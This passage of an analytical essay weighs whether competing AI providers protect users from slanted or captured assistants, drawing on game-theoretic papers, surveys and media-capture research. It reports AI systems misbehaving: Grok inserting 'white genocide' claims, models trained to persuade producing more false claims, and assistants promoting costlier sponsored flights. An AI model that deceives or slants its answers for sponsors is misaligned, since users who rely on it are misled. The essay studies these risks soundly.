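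Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and features. Their choices implied that avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month to them. An advertiser who pays for a place in an assistant's answers buys a little control over its objective. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, a provider could sell such places and keep its typical user as long as leaving would cost that user more than $6.46 a month. People also have to know what a provider is doing before they can leave because of it. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's provider used their conversations to train its models, though more than 80% said they were worried about how it used their data.

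Businesses can switch more easily on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many providers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps there commonly used several models at once. Yet customers paid a large premium for some of them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of the text and cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text). Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost $0.23 per million tokens and performed about 90% as well.

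*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats that premium as a sign of switching costs. The premium is weak evidence of such costs, because OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and many customers may have thought the better performance worth the money. The same paper mentions that Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, so a large enough price difference can lead even a growing company to leave.

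### Did Grok's users leave?

A 2025 incident involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided a rough test of whether users punish a provider for a slanted system. On 14 May somebody changed the instructions that Grok received before answering questions on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It then published Grok's instructions.

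That did not prevent another scandal in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact reports that it named Hitler after a user asked which historical figure could best deal with a troll's post about children killed in the Texas floods. An expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought that changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic material. The May episode is the clearer case of someone using the system to push a view, because xAI said the new instructions concerned a political topic, while the July answers may not have been what anyone wanted.

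People noticed quickly both times because the answers were absurd and Grok had posted them in public. A slight preference for one side of a tax debate would have been much harder to notice, especially in private conversations.

Users did not obviously leave Grok in large numbers. Kantrowitz (2026) reports figures from the research firm Apptopia showing that Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026. Some users may have left while others arrived, and Grok might have grown faster without the scandals. Some of the new users may also have liked its politics. But a provider would not have learned from these figures that slanting its chatbot was ruinous.

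Grok's downloads did fall later, from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to Gizmodo's *Grok is a flop but it may not matter to Elon Musk*. But downloads measure new interest and don't count the people who leave. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* links the fall to international bans and restrictions on a feature that many people had used to make explicit fake images. That explanation offers little support for the idea that users were punishing Grok for opinions it had expressed the year before.

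Users reacted faster to a dispute over military AI. In February 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). Claude became the top US app, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), even though the Pentagon had agreed to similar limits with OpenAI. ChatGPT was still the main assistant of 58% of users in Zou's June survey, so the protest did not cause its use to collapse. But the protest suggests that people will leave over a company's conduct when the news is prominent and there is an obvious alternative.

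### Harm to outsiders and systems chosen by others

The freedom to leave protects users from a system that harms them, but it doesn't protect other people when the system harms them to please its users. Grok's downloads surged at the start of 2026, just as news broke that it would produce undressed images of people, including children, on request. The people in the pictures could not stop this by cancelling a subscription, and a more restrained competitor could expect to lose the customers who wanted the feature. Governments imposed the restrictions that followed.

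Brennan and Buchanan's model has the same weakness when a service benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it. If only one region provides the service, that region loses its taxpayers. Similarly, an AI provider that protects outsiders in ways that disadvantage its users risks losing those users.

People are often affected by a system they did not choose. Zou found that users bought only 28% of the paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot, while employers and schools provided the rest. An employee who thinks the company's assistant treats staff unfairly may have to change jobs to escape it. The employer can change suppliers much more easily, so competition gives suppliers a reason to please the employer, perhaps by monitoring staff more closely.

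The same is true when a state makes the choice. If a ministry picks one of four AI systems to assess benefit claims, the suppliers compete for the ministry's approval, but claimants still have nowhere else to apply. In the health example, the £50 limit on what a controller can take from each patient holds only if patients choose the system themselves. If the government chooses for them, they have to rely on elections, courts and complaints, as they would under a single planner.

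## Can rival AI systems with biased objectives still serve their users?

Leaving a biased AI system helps only if something better is available. If drug companies own every AI medical assistant, a doctor who leaves one biased assistant will end up with another. Some computer scientists have shown that the doctor may still get nearly honest advice, provided the assistants are biased in different directions. Control of any one assistant would then be worth little, because rival companies would have reason to correct its advice.

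### What a lone adviser can get away with

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied a biased system with no rival. The system has the answers to several yes-or-no questions, while the user knows only how likely each answer is. The user wants to guess correctly as often as possible, but the system's objective is for the user to guess "yes" as often as possible.

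Suppose a new drug suits 30% of patients, and only the maker's AI system can identify them. Without advice, the doctor would never prescribe the drug and would be right for 70% of patients. The system can recommend the drug for everyone it suits and for three in seven of the others, or 60% of all patients. Half of those recommendations are correct, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. The system is always right about the remaining 40%, so the doctor is still right for 70% of patients. The maker sells twice as much of the drug as it would with honest advice.

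The doctor gains nothing here despite knowing exactly how the system slants its advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that users never gain from such a system when the questions are unrelated to one another. When the questions are related, the user can learn something useful, but their score is at most one and a half times what it would be without the system.

### A condition for rivals to do better

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar game with several biased providers. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its system replies at every point in a conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user learns the rules, talks to the systems, works out what is probably true and chooses an action. Each provider's utility is a score from 0 to 1 that depends on the user's action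 and the facts.

Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's utility from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for the utilities of the *k* providers. The condition is that there are weights *w*, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities, shifted up or down by a constant, is always within *ε* of the user's. This can hold even if no single provider wants what the user wants. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' utilities is called their convex hull.

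Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers care about patients but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two drug makers, and each adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug. For one patient, the (invented) figures might be:

| Option | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Drug B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
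| No drug | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the two drugs are the only options, the makers' average is exactly 0.10 above the doctor's utility for each drug. Subtracting 0.10 gives the doctor's utility, so *ε* is zero, even though maker A alone would choose the wrong drug.

This no longer works when prescribing nothing is also an option, because neither maker adds anything to that option's value. The average is still 0.10 too high for both drugs but is correct for prescribing nothing. The best constant to add is −0.05, which leaves the average 0.05 too high for each drug and 0.05 too low for prescribing nothing, and no other weights do better. The error remains because the makers' preferences between the two drugs cancel out, but both makers lean towards prescribing something and no provider leans towards prescribing nothing.

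### Why the average matters

In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to a different rule. Any of them could switch to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use, and the doctor would then learn the best treatment and prescribe it, whichever provider switched. Each provider must therefore do at least as well in equilibrium as under honest advice, and so the weighted average of their utilities must be at least as high. That average is within *ε* of the doctor's own utility in both cases, so the doctor loses at most 2*ε* compared with honest advice. In the example, the doctor loses nothing with two options and at most 0.10 with three.

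The actual loss may be smaller. Maker A earns nothing from drug B, so it agrees with the doctor about which patients need drug B and has a reason to expose its rival's unnecessary prescriptions. Suppose instead each maker gained 0.10 from either drug, perhaps because each owned shares in the other. The average and the error would be the same, but neither maker would have a reason to mention that a patient would do slightly better without treatment.

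This argument assumes that the doctor consults every system, makes the best possible use of them, and could have learned the best treatment from a perfectly aligned system. Collina and colleagues also prove two results for other kinds of user.

One result concerns a user who does not plan strategically. At each turn, this user honestly reports how good each option looks, and at the end is more likely to choose options that look better. The result also assumes that the user's information and the systems' information overlap, so having one makes the other less useful. The user may then lose 2*ε*, plus an allowance for imperfect choices and another for imperfect learning. The allowance for learning makes this a weak guarantee in practice. With three options, the formula requires about 900 trillion rounds of conversation to ensure, with 99% probability, that the user's estimates are within 0.1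 of the right values. Real conversations might reach that accuracy far sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

The other result concerns a user who tests every system and then relies only on the best, as a hospital might before signing a contract. It holds regardless of how much an aligned system could teach the user. The hospital's outcome is within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned system could have achieved for it. This result is the closest of the three to how organisations buy AI, though it ignores switching costs.

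In all three cases, the providers care about what the user does, not whether the user chooses them. In Brennan and Buchanan's theory, a greedy government gives up its surplus because it would otherwise lose its residents. A drug maker in this model offers better advice because it dislikes the prescriptions that result from its rival's advice.

The providers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer behaves as the judge's only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further information. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, and the judge acquits everyone the lawyer vouches for. The judge is then right two-thirds of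 the time, no more often than by convicting every defendant without any advice. If the lawyers take each other into account, the judge is always right in equilibrium.

These results suggest that capturing one system is worth much less to a lobby when there are suitable rivals. The weights can be zero, so a captured system does not weaken the guarantee if the remaining systems still satisfy the condition. But the guarantee is weaker if one company captures all the systems. If both systems in the example added 0.2 to drug A, the error would be 0.10 and the doctor could lose up to 0.20.

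### Do real preferences satisfy the condition?

Opposed commercial interests are one way to satisfy the condition. Another is for every company to aim at the user's values and miss in a random direction, so that the misses average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many systems this takes. With three treatments and ten possible sets of facts, about 1,400 independently trained systems would be enough to bring the error down to 0.05 with 95% probability. With five systems, the formula allows an error of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Systems trained on similar data may also miss in the same direction.

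The formula covers the worst case and weights every system equally, so the average might do better in practice. To test this, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset while playing an ordinary person with common sense. They treated these ratings as the user's values. They then reworded the instructions 100 ways and treated the ratings from each version as a separate, slightly misaligned system. The best weighted average of the 100 systems had a squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single system.

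A similar test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with the average rating from real viewers as the target. The best weighted average cut the error by about 71%, or 75% if the weights did not have to add up to one. A simple average did worse than the best single system, so the choice of weights matters. The theory requires only that such weights exist, not that users know them. The results were similar when the simulated systems had more distinct personalities, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

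The third test used the OpinionQA dataset to compare individual Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with those of nine language models. The best weighted combination of models again matched people more closely than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for small games with up to six providers, in which the user picks the best system. The user never did worse than the theory predicts, and usually did better. In most of these games, the user did much better with two providers than with one.

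The simulated personas show that different errors can cancel, and that a good weighted average can exist when no single system is good, but they can't show that the biases of real companies would cancel. In the ETHICS test, one model played both the user and all 100 systems, and each set of instructions was an attempt to say the same thing. The test included no financial incentive to recommend a product. Far fewer than 100 companies make leading models. The OpinionQA test is more realistic because the people were real and different developers had built the models, but answers to survey questions reveal little about what a company would do for an advertiser. All three tests measure average error, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error.

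Advertising could easily produce a bias that providers share. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper also cites a test in which 23 leading models were gently encouraged to recommend a sponsored flight, and most did, though it cost about twice as much as the alternative. Rival assistants might promote different airlines, and those biases could cancel out, but if airlines pay every provider, none has a commercial reason to have its assistant suggest staying at home.

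### One policy for everyone

A real AI provider has many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, February 2026) extends the theory to this case. It compares personalised systems, which can follow a different conversation rule for each user, with anonymous ones, which follow the same rule for everyone. Each user tests the available systems and picks one.

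The condition now requires that a provider's utility split into separate pieces, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility be close to a weighted combination of the pieces that concern that user. If this holds and the systems are personalised, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned system that knew whatever the providers all know. The condition need only hold for some providers, so others whose interests don't fit it can enter the market without weakening the guarantee.

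Anonymous systems can fail completely under the same condition. Suppose two AI companies know which of 20 investments will succeed, and they advise two firms. Finding the right investment is worth 1 to a firm, doing nothing is worth 0.1, and a blind guess is worth 0.05 on average. The first company gains 1/3 if Firm 1 succeeds and 2/3 if Firm 2 does nothing. The second company has the opposite preferences.

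If both AI companies keep quiet, both firms do nothing and each company gets 2/3. If either company revealed the answer, both firms would use it and that company would get only 1/3. Both companies therefore keep quiet, and each firm gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalised systems, the first company can tell Firm 1 privately and the second can tell Firm 2. Both firms then get 1, and each company gets 1/3, less than the 2/3 it would have got if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in economics that companies able to set a separate price for each customer can compete away their own profits.

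The anonymous category includes open or open-weight models. These are among the easiest AI systems to leave, yet this theory offers their users a weaker guarantee. Collina and colleagues can restore the stronger guarantee under a stricter condition, that each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, so that no provider wants any user to stay ignorant. The providers must also be able to reveal everything they know, or at least use a round of conversation to ask who the user is.

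Even then, one new user can undo the guarantee for everyone else. In an example with a single provider, an existing user's score falls from 1 to 2/3 because the provider wants to keep the newcomer uninformed and can only do so by keeping both users uninformed. Newcomers don't cause this harm when systems are personalised.

Collina and colleagues tested the two conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, and found that the error was 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition. Some groups were harder to serve than others. Among political groups, the models were worst at matching people who called themselves very conservative.

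The theory leaves out a drawback of personalisation. If a provider follows a separate rule for each person, nobody else sees that rule, so each user has to detect a slant alone, without the public attention that exposed Grok's.

### When users can't check the answers

All these guarantees assume that users know how each system behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined what happens when an audience sees only the finished message. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

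The models were instructed to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and posts about news articles, while staying faithful to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check for dishonest or harmful content.

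The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in wins | False or unsupported claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
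| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. With these measures included, bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was unsupported claims in Llama's social media posts, which decreased after training.

The increases look more dramatic in relative terms, and the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% appears in the paper's abstract as "188.6% more disinformation". The test for disinformation was also narrow, since it checked only whether a text contained figures that were missing from the source. In one example, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material.

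El and Zou also showed human volunteers pairs of sales pitches from Llama, and the volunteers preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. The evidence that the training increases dishonesty is weaker than the evidence that it works. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

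The simulated audience also could not look anything up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts. Each model trained on a choice between two of its own drafts, so the experiment doesn't compare rivalry with monopoly. A single company that wanted more sales or more attention could train its model the same way and get the same results.

*Moloch's Bargain* describes a setting that violates Collina and colleagues' assumption that users understand the systems they are dealing with. In their theory, a customer would know how often a sales system invents a silicone case and would discount the claim accordingly. El and Zou's simulated customers saw two pitches and could not tell which was accurate. The motives also differ, because El and Zou's models learned to be chosen, whereas Collina's providers care only about what the user does. But wanting to be chosen need not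 make a provider dishonest. If a hospital could measure how patients fared under each system, a provider would have to give good advice to win the contract. When the customer judges only the wording, a provider can gain from a pleasing falsehood.

Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a request for a table, about thirty tokens long, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But users have to suspect bias before they take the trouble to ask.

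Market safeguards can also limit deception by sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online markets with AI agents as the traders. When the market combined reputation scores with warrants, a form of guarantee, there was almost no deception, even when sellers faced higher fees or a debt crisis. A price war, however, raised deception to about the level seen with reputation scores alone.

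## Does it cost more to capture several systems than one?

Rival AI systems can correct one another's biases only while their controllers remain independent. A lobby with enough money might pay all the controllers to keep quiet about the same thing. Economists have studied this problem in the news business, where the buyer of silence is usually a government with something to hide. The simplest case has only one buyer, so the cost of capture depends on how much each seller can demand.

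### The price of a news outlet's silence

Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled a politician in office who may be good or bad. Voters can't tell which before the election. If the politician is bad, all *n* news outlets may obtain proof. They can't invent stories, so each outlet either publishes the proof or stays silent. Voters elect the challenger if they see the proof and otherwise keep the incumbent, who gains *r* from another term. Only the outlets that publish share the extra revenue of *a*, so if *m* of them publish, each earns *a*/*m*.

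The incumbent can secretly offer each media owner a payment. A payment of *t* costs the incumbent *t* and is worth *t*/*τ* to the owner, where *τ* measures how hard it is to pass money or favours to the media. The owner gets the full value if *τ* is 1 and half of it if *τ* is 2.

Suppose there are four outlets and *a* is 10. The incumbent must pay each owner at least 10 to keep quiet, even though each would earn only 2.5 if all four published. A single published story would ruin the incumbent, who therefore pays either every owner or none. An owner who receives an offer can infer that the other three are selling their silence too, so by refusing, this owner would have the story alone and earn the whole 10.

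Owners therefore accept only if *t*/*τ* is at least *a*. Each outlet costs *τa*, and the whole industry costs *nτa*. The incumbent gains by paying this only if it is less than *r*, so capture happens only if

*n* < *r*/(*τa*).

If *r* is 45 and *τ* is 1, the incumbent can buy four outlets for 40 and gain 5. With five outlets, the total would be 50, so the incumbent pays nobody and all five publish. If owners received only half the value of each payment, each outlet would cost 20, and three outlets would be enough to keep the press free.

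Each new outlet therefore adds 10 to the cost of silencing them all, even though it reduces what the others earn from honest reporting. The owners profit from capture, since four of them together receive 40 for suppressing a story that would have earned them 10.

When anyone can open a news outlet, a captured industry can have more outlets than an honest one, and so look more competitive. Suppose journalists find proof against a bad incumbent half the time, and running an outlet costs 2. Honest reporting would bring in 5 on average, enough to support two outlets but not three. But the incumbent could afford to bribe two, and the chance of a bribe of 10 would attract more owners. Besley and Prat's formula implies that four outlets would open and the incumbent would capture them all.

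Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in the countries with concentrated ownership. But long-serving rulers may have arranged for their friends to own the newspapers, and Besley and Prat don't treat these figures as evidence of cause and effect.

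### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Peru in the late 1990s provides unusually detailed evidence of what capture costs. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and media owners. He demanded receipts and filmed the negotiations. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when Fujimori was seeking a third term.

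| Who received the bribes | Total per month | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes in Congress |
| Judges | About $250,000 | Three of five judges in the Supreme Court |
| Television channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The figure for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no amounts for 26 of the judges involved.

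Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so few could hold out for a high price, and most of those he paid received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. Television owners could demand more, because any popular channel could expose him even if he had bought all the others. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month.

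McMillan and Zoido consider other reasons for the difference. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have tempted them. But the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe. Television may also have been more dangerous to the government. People are more willing to protest when they expect others to join them, and viewers of a broadcast know that many other people have learned the same thing.

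These prices fit the idea that a seller can charge more when the buyer needs every seller. They don't show how many channels would have made capture unaffordable, but Peru's five private broadcasters were too few. Montesinos's intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000, according to his bookkeeper, so he could pay for television and still have most of the money left.

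Montesinos could also use force. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. In 1997 his channel reported on the torture of intelligence agents and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government then stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, which he needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders. Channel 2 later signed a contract letting Montesinos control its news for $500,000 a month.

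The seizure set off demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning it. Using force therefore had drawbacks too, but the threat of it probably limited what other owners dared to ask for.

### The channel he left alone

Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel that most Peruvians couldn't afford and that had only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners valued the paper's reputation and might have refused his money. In one recording Montesinos scoffed at the newspaper's print run of 80,000 and said Channel 4 worried him because it reached 2 million people.

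On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played one of Montesinos's own tapes at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the other television owners to play the story down and warned them that they would fall with him, but they began showing the tape too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

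Channel N was the first to broadcast the tape, but it is hard to say how much difference the channel made. Somebody had to get the tape out of Montesinos's office, and Olivera had to take the risk of playing it. The newspaper *La República* carried a transcript the next day, so some of the public would have learned of the bribe without Channel N. Kouri himself helped spread the news by claiming on television that the money was a personal loan. McMillan and Zoido can only guess why the bribed channels disobeyed, but they suggest that so many people had seen or heard about the tape that the channels could no longer ignore it.

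Independent newspapers and magazines had reported abuses before the 2000 election, but the few free outlets had small audiences, and their ordinary reporting did not bring Fujimori down. They succeeded when they had a film that Montesinos could not plausibly explain away and larger channels showed it to a wider audience.

### When the buyer can ignore some outlets

Besley and Prat's result depends on one independent outlet being enough to inform every voter. The incumbent must therefore buy all the outlets, so each owner can demand as much as a monopolist would earn from the story.

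In an extension of the model, some viewers never switch from their usual outlet. If nobody switches, the incumbent only has to silence outlets that together have half the audience. With *a* at 10 and *τ* at 1, that costs about 5, however many outlets there are. Splitting a single outlet into two equal ones would reduce the price from 10 to 5, because the incumbent could buy one and ignore the other. If 60% of viewers would switch, the incumbent again has to buy every outlet, but each owner has less to gain by publishing alone, so it would take seven outlets instead of five to raise the total price above 45.

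Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) show in *The Price of Silence* that competition can make capture cheaper still. In their model, some voters look for political news wherever it appears. The others read a single outlet for its sport or gossip and see political news only if that outlet publishes it. A politician needs half the vote to win, so if fewer than half of voters look for political news, the politician can let some outlets publish a damaging story and still win.

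Leaving an outlet free also makes the others cheaper to bribe. An owner who refuses a bribe must share the interested readers with the outlets already publishing the story. Trombetta and Rossignoli also assume that profits rise faster than readership, which can happen when outlets sell advertising as well as news. Small outlets then have little profit to lose by staying silent.

In one of their examples, 40% of voters look for political news, an outlet's profit is the square of its share of readers, and another term is worth 1 to the politician. Their formula gives these prices:

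| Outlets in the market | Outlets to buy | Price of each | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The politician can afford to capture every outlet in a market of three, but not in a market of four or five. In a market of five, a single free outlet would inform the 40% of voters who look for political news and a fifth of the rest, or 52% in total. In a market of six, it would inform exactly half of voters, and in the model the incumbent wins a tie. The politician can therefore leave one outlet free and buy the other five for less than a third of what all five would cost in a market of five.

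In the original example, the total price falls towards zero as the number of outlets grows, but this depends on how profits grow. If profits rose only in proportion to readership, adding a sixth outlet would still halve the total price, from 2 to 1, but adding more outlets would not bring it close to zero.

The evidence doesn't settle which model is more accurate. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite a study of Italian towns in which new newspapers made incumbents more likely to win re-election, as their theory would suggest. But another of Besley and Prat's extensions allows for the same pattern in a free press, because politicians under closer scrutiny may behave better and give voters less reason to remove them. Trombetta and Rossignoli also cite a study of American newspapers in the late nineteenth century, which found less partisan bias where there was more competition but could not establish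 whether politicians had caused that bias by capturing the newspapers.

Evidence from Peru partly supports each side. Montesinos concentrated on the outlets with the largest audiences and ignored several others, as Trombetta and Rossignoli would predict. This worked until the Kouri tape spread from a channel he had considered too small to matter.

### Splitting a regulator in two

A government can also make capture harder by dividing an official's powers. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) considers regulators who are willing to make corrupt deals with the firm they supervise. It finds that splitting tasks and information among several such regulators can limit what each can do for the firm and make corrupt deals easier to prevent.

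For example, suppose a favour is worth either £4 million or £10 million to a firm, depending on its costs. A regulator who knows the costs can demand nearly £10 million when the favour is worth that much. If only another agency knows the costs, the regulator must ask for no more than £4 million to be sure the firm will accept. A government that rewards regulators for honesty then has to match a bribe of £4 million instead of £10 million. Laffont and Martimort's result also depends on regulators making only offers that the firm is certain to accept.

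Separation also has drawbacks. Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, modelled two regulators who supervise the same firm. If the regulators don't fully coordinate, they monitor the firm more heavily but set easier cost targets for it. The result is worse than fully coordinated regulators could achieve with the same limited information.

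American shipping provided a test of the theory. After 1950 the Federal Maritime Board regulated shipping lines' rates and agreements, while the Maritime Administration promoted the country's merchant fleet. The Federal Maritime Board's *Annual Report 1960* (1960) explains that the Board's chairman was also Maritime Administrator, so one person headed both agencies. According to the Maritime Administration, the Board became an independent agency in 1961 and took the name Federal Maritime Commission. If the old arrangement had favoured the shipping lines, separating the two agencies should have hurt the lines' shareholders.

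*Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, published in 2003, used share prices to test whether the split was bad news for shipping lines. Economists usually do this with an event study, which estimates how a share price would have moved on a given day without the news and attributes any difference from the actual movement to the news. For example, if the market rose by 1% and shares in a shipping line that usually follows the market fell by 2%, the news would account for a fall of about 3 percentage points. The study found strong evidence that investors expected the split to hurt shipping lines, and weaker evidence that industries with more exports than imports gained.

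This supports Laffont and Martimort's theory, but share prices measure what investors expected, and other news can move them too. In a companion study, *Exclusive Contracts And Market Power* (2003), Marín and Sicotte found that a long legal and political fight over contracts tying customers to particular shipping lines also affected the lines' share prices.

The new regulator was not very strict. Richard Sicotte, who co-wrote the study of the split, told a congressional subcommittee that he knew of no case in which the Commission had tried to block an agreement between shipping lines (*Statement of Richard Sicotte*, 2026). The Commission had let two large alliances go ahead without addressing the Justice Department's objections. In the 2024 financial year, the members of three alliances carried nearly 90% of American trade by sea across the Atlantic and Pacific.

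Part of the explanation may be that one government agency promotes shipping and another reviews agreements, so a shipping line that wants approval for an alliance has to win over only one of them. Sicotte suggested having the Commission review agreements jointly with the Justice Department and requiring it to address the Department's objections. Shipping lines would then need to satisfy both, much as Besley and Prat's incumbent has to buy every outlet.

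### Hiding a fact from AI users

Suppose a drug company wants to hide a side effect from patients who consult AI assistants, and hiding it is worth 45 to the company. Five providers each run an assistant, and any provider that revealed the side effect alone would gain 10 in new business. The company would have to pay each provider 10 to stay silent, for a total of 50, so it would not try. Having several systems protects patients here in the way Besley and Prat describe.

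The protection is weaker if honesty brings in little business. A newspaper that breaks a scandal can expect to sell more copies, but an assistant that mentions a side effect in a private conversation may attract hardly any new subscribers. If being the only provider to reveal the side effect were worth just 0.1, the company could afford to silence more than 400 assistants.

Private conversations also make it less likely that one honest system will inform everyone, because patients whose own assistant says nothing have no reason to ask another. Regular public tests could help. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a system that collected BBC News stories in six languages every day for two weeks and put questions about them to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. The paper made all the answers public. A similar test of medical assistants might show that one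 mentions a side effect and the others don't, and journalists could then report it.

Some facts are also hard to find. In another of Besley and Prat's extensions, outlets differ in how well they investigate, and the incumbent has to pay only those that find the proof. If only two of the five AI systems could find the side effect in the medical data, the drug company could hide it for 20. Adding weaker systems to the market would not raise that price. The systems may also share data or an underlying model, and the company might then be able to suppress the fact at its source.

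A provider may be easier to reward when it has other businesses. Besley and Prat point out that until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, so a government could have rewarded it by restricting imports of Asian cars. A drug company could similarly reward an AI provider by buying its cloud services. Governments have more favours to offer than companies do, and they can pressure every provider at once.

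Even honest assistants may make it easier to capture the news they pass on. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) measured ownership in 77 countries and the sources that seven AI systems cited. Ownership concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of squared market shares), was equivalent to having fewer than three equal-sized owners in some countries and more than ten in others. The study predicts that if readers follow the systems' citations, news audiences will become more concentrated, especially in countries where ownership is now widely spread. A government that wanted to influence most readers would then have fewer owners to deal with.

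### Buying the largest system

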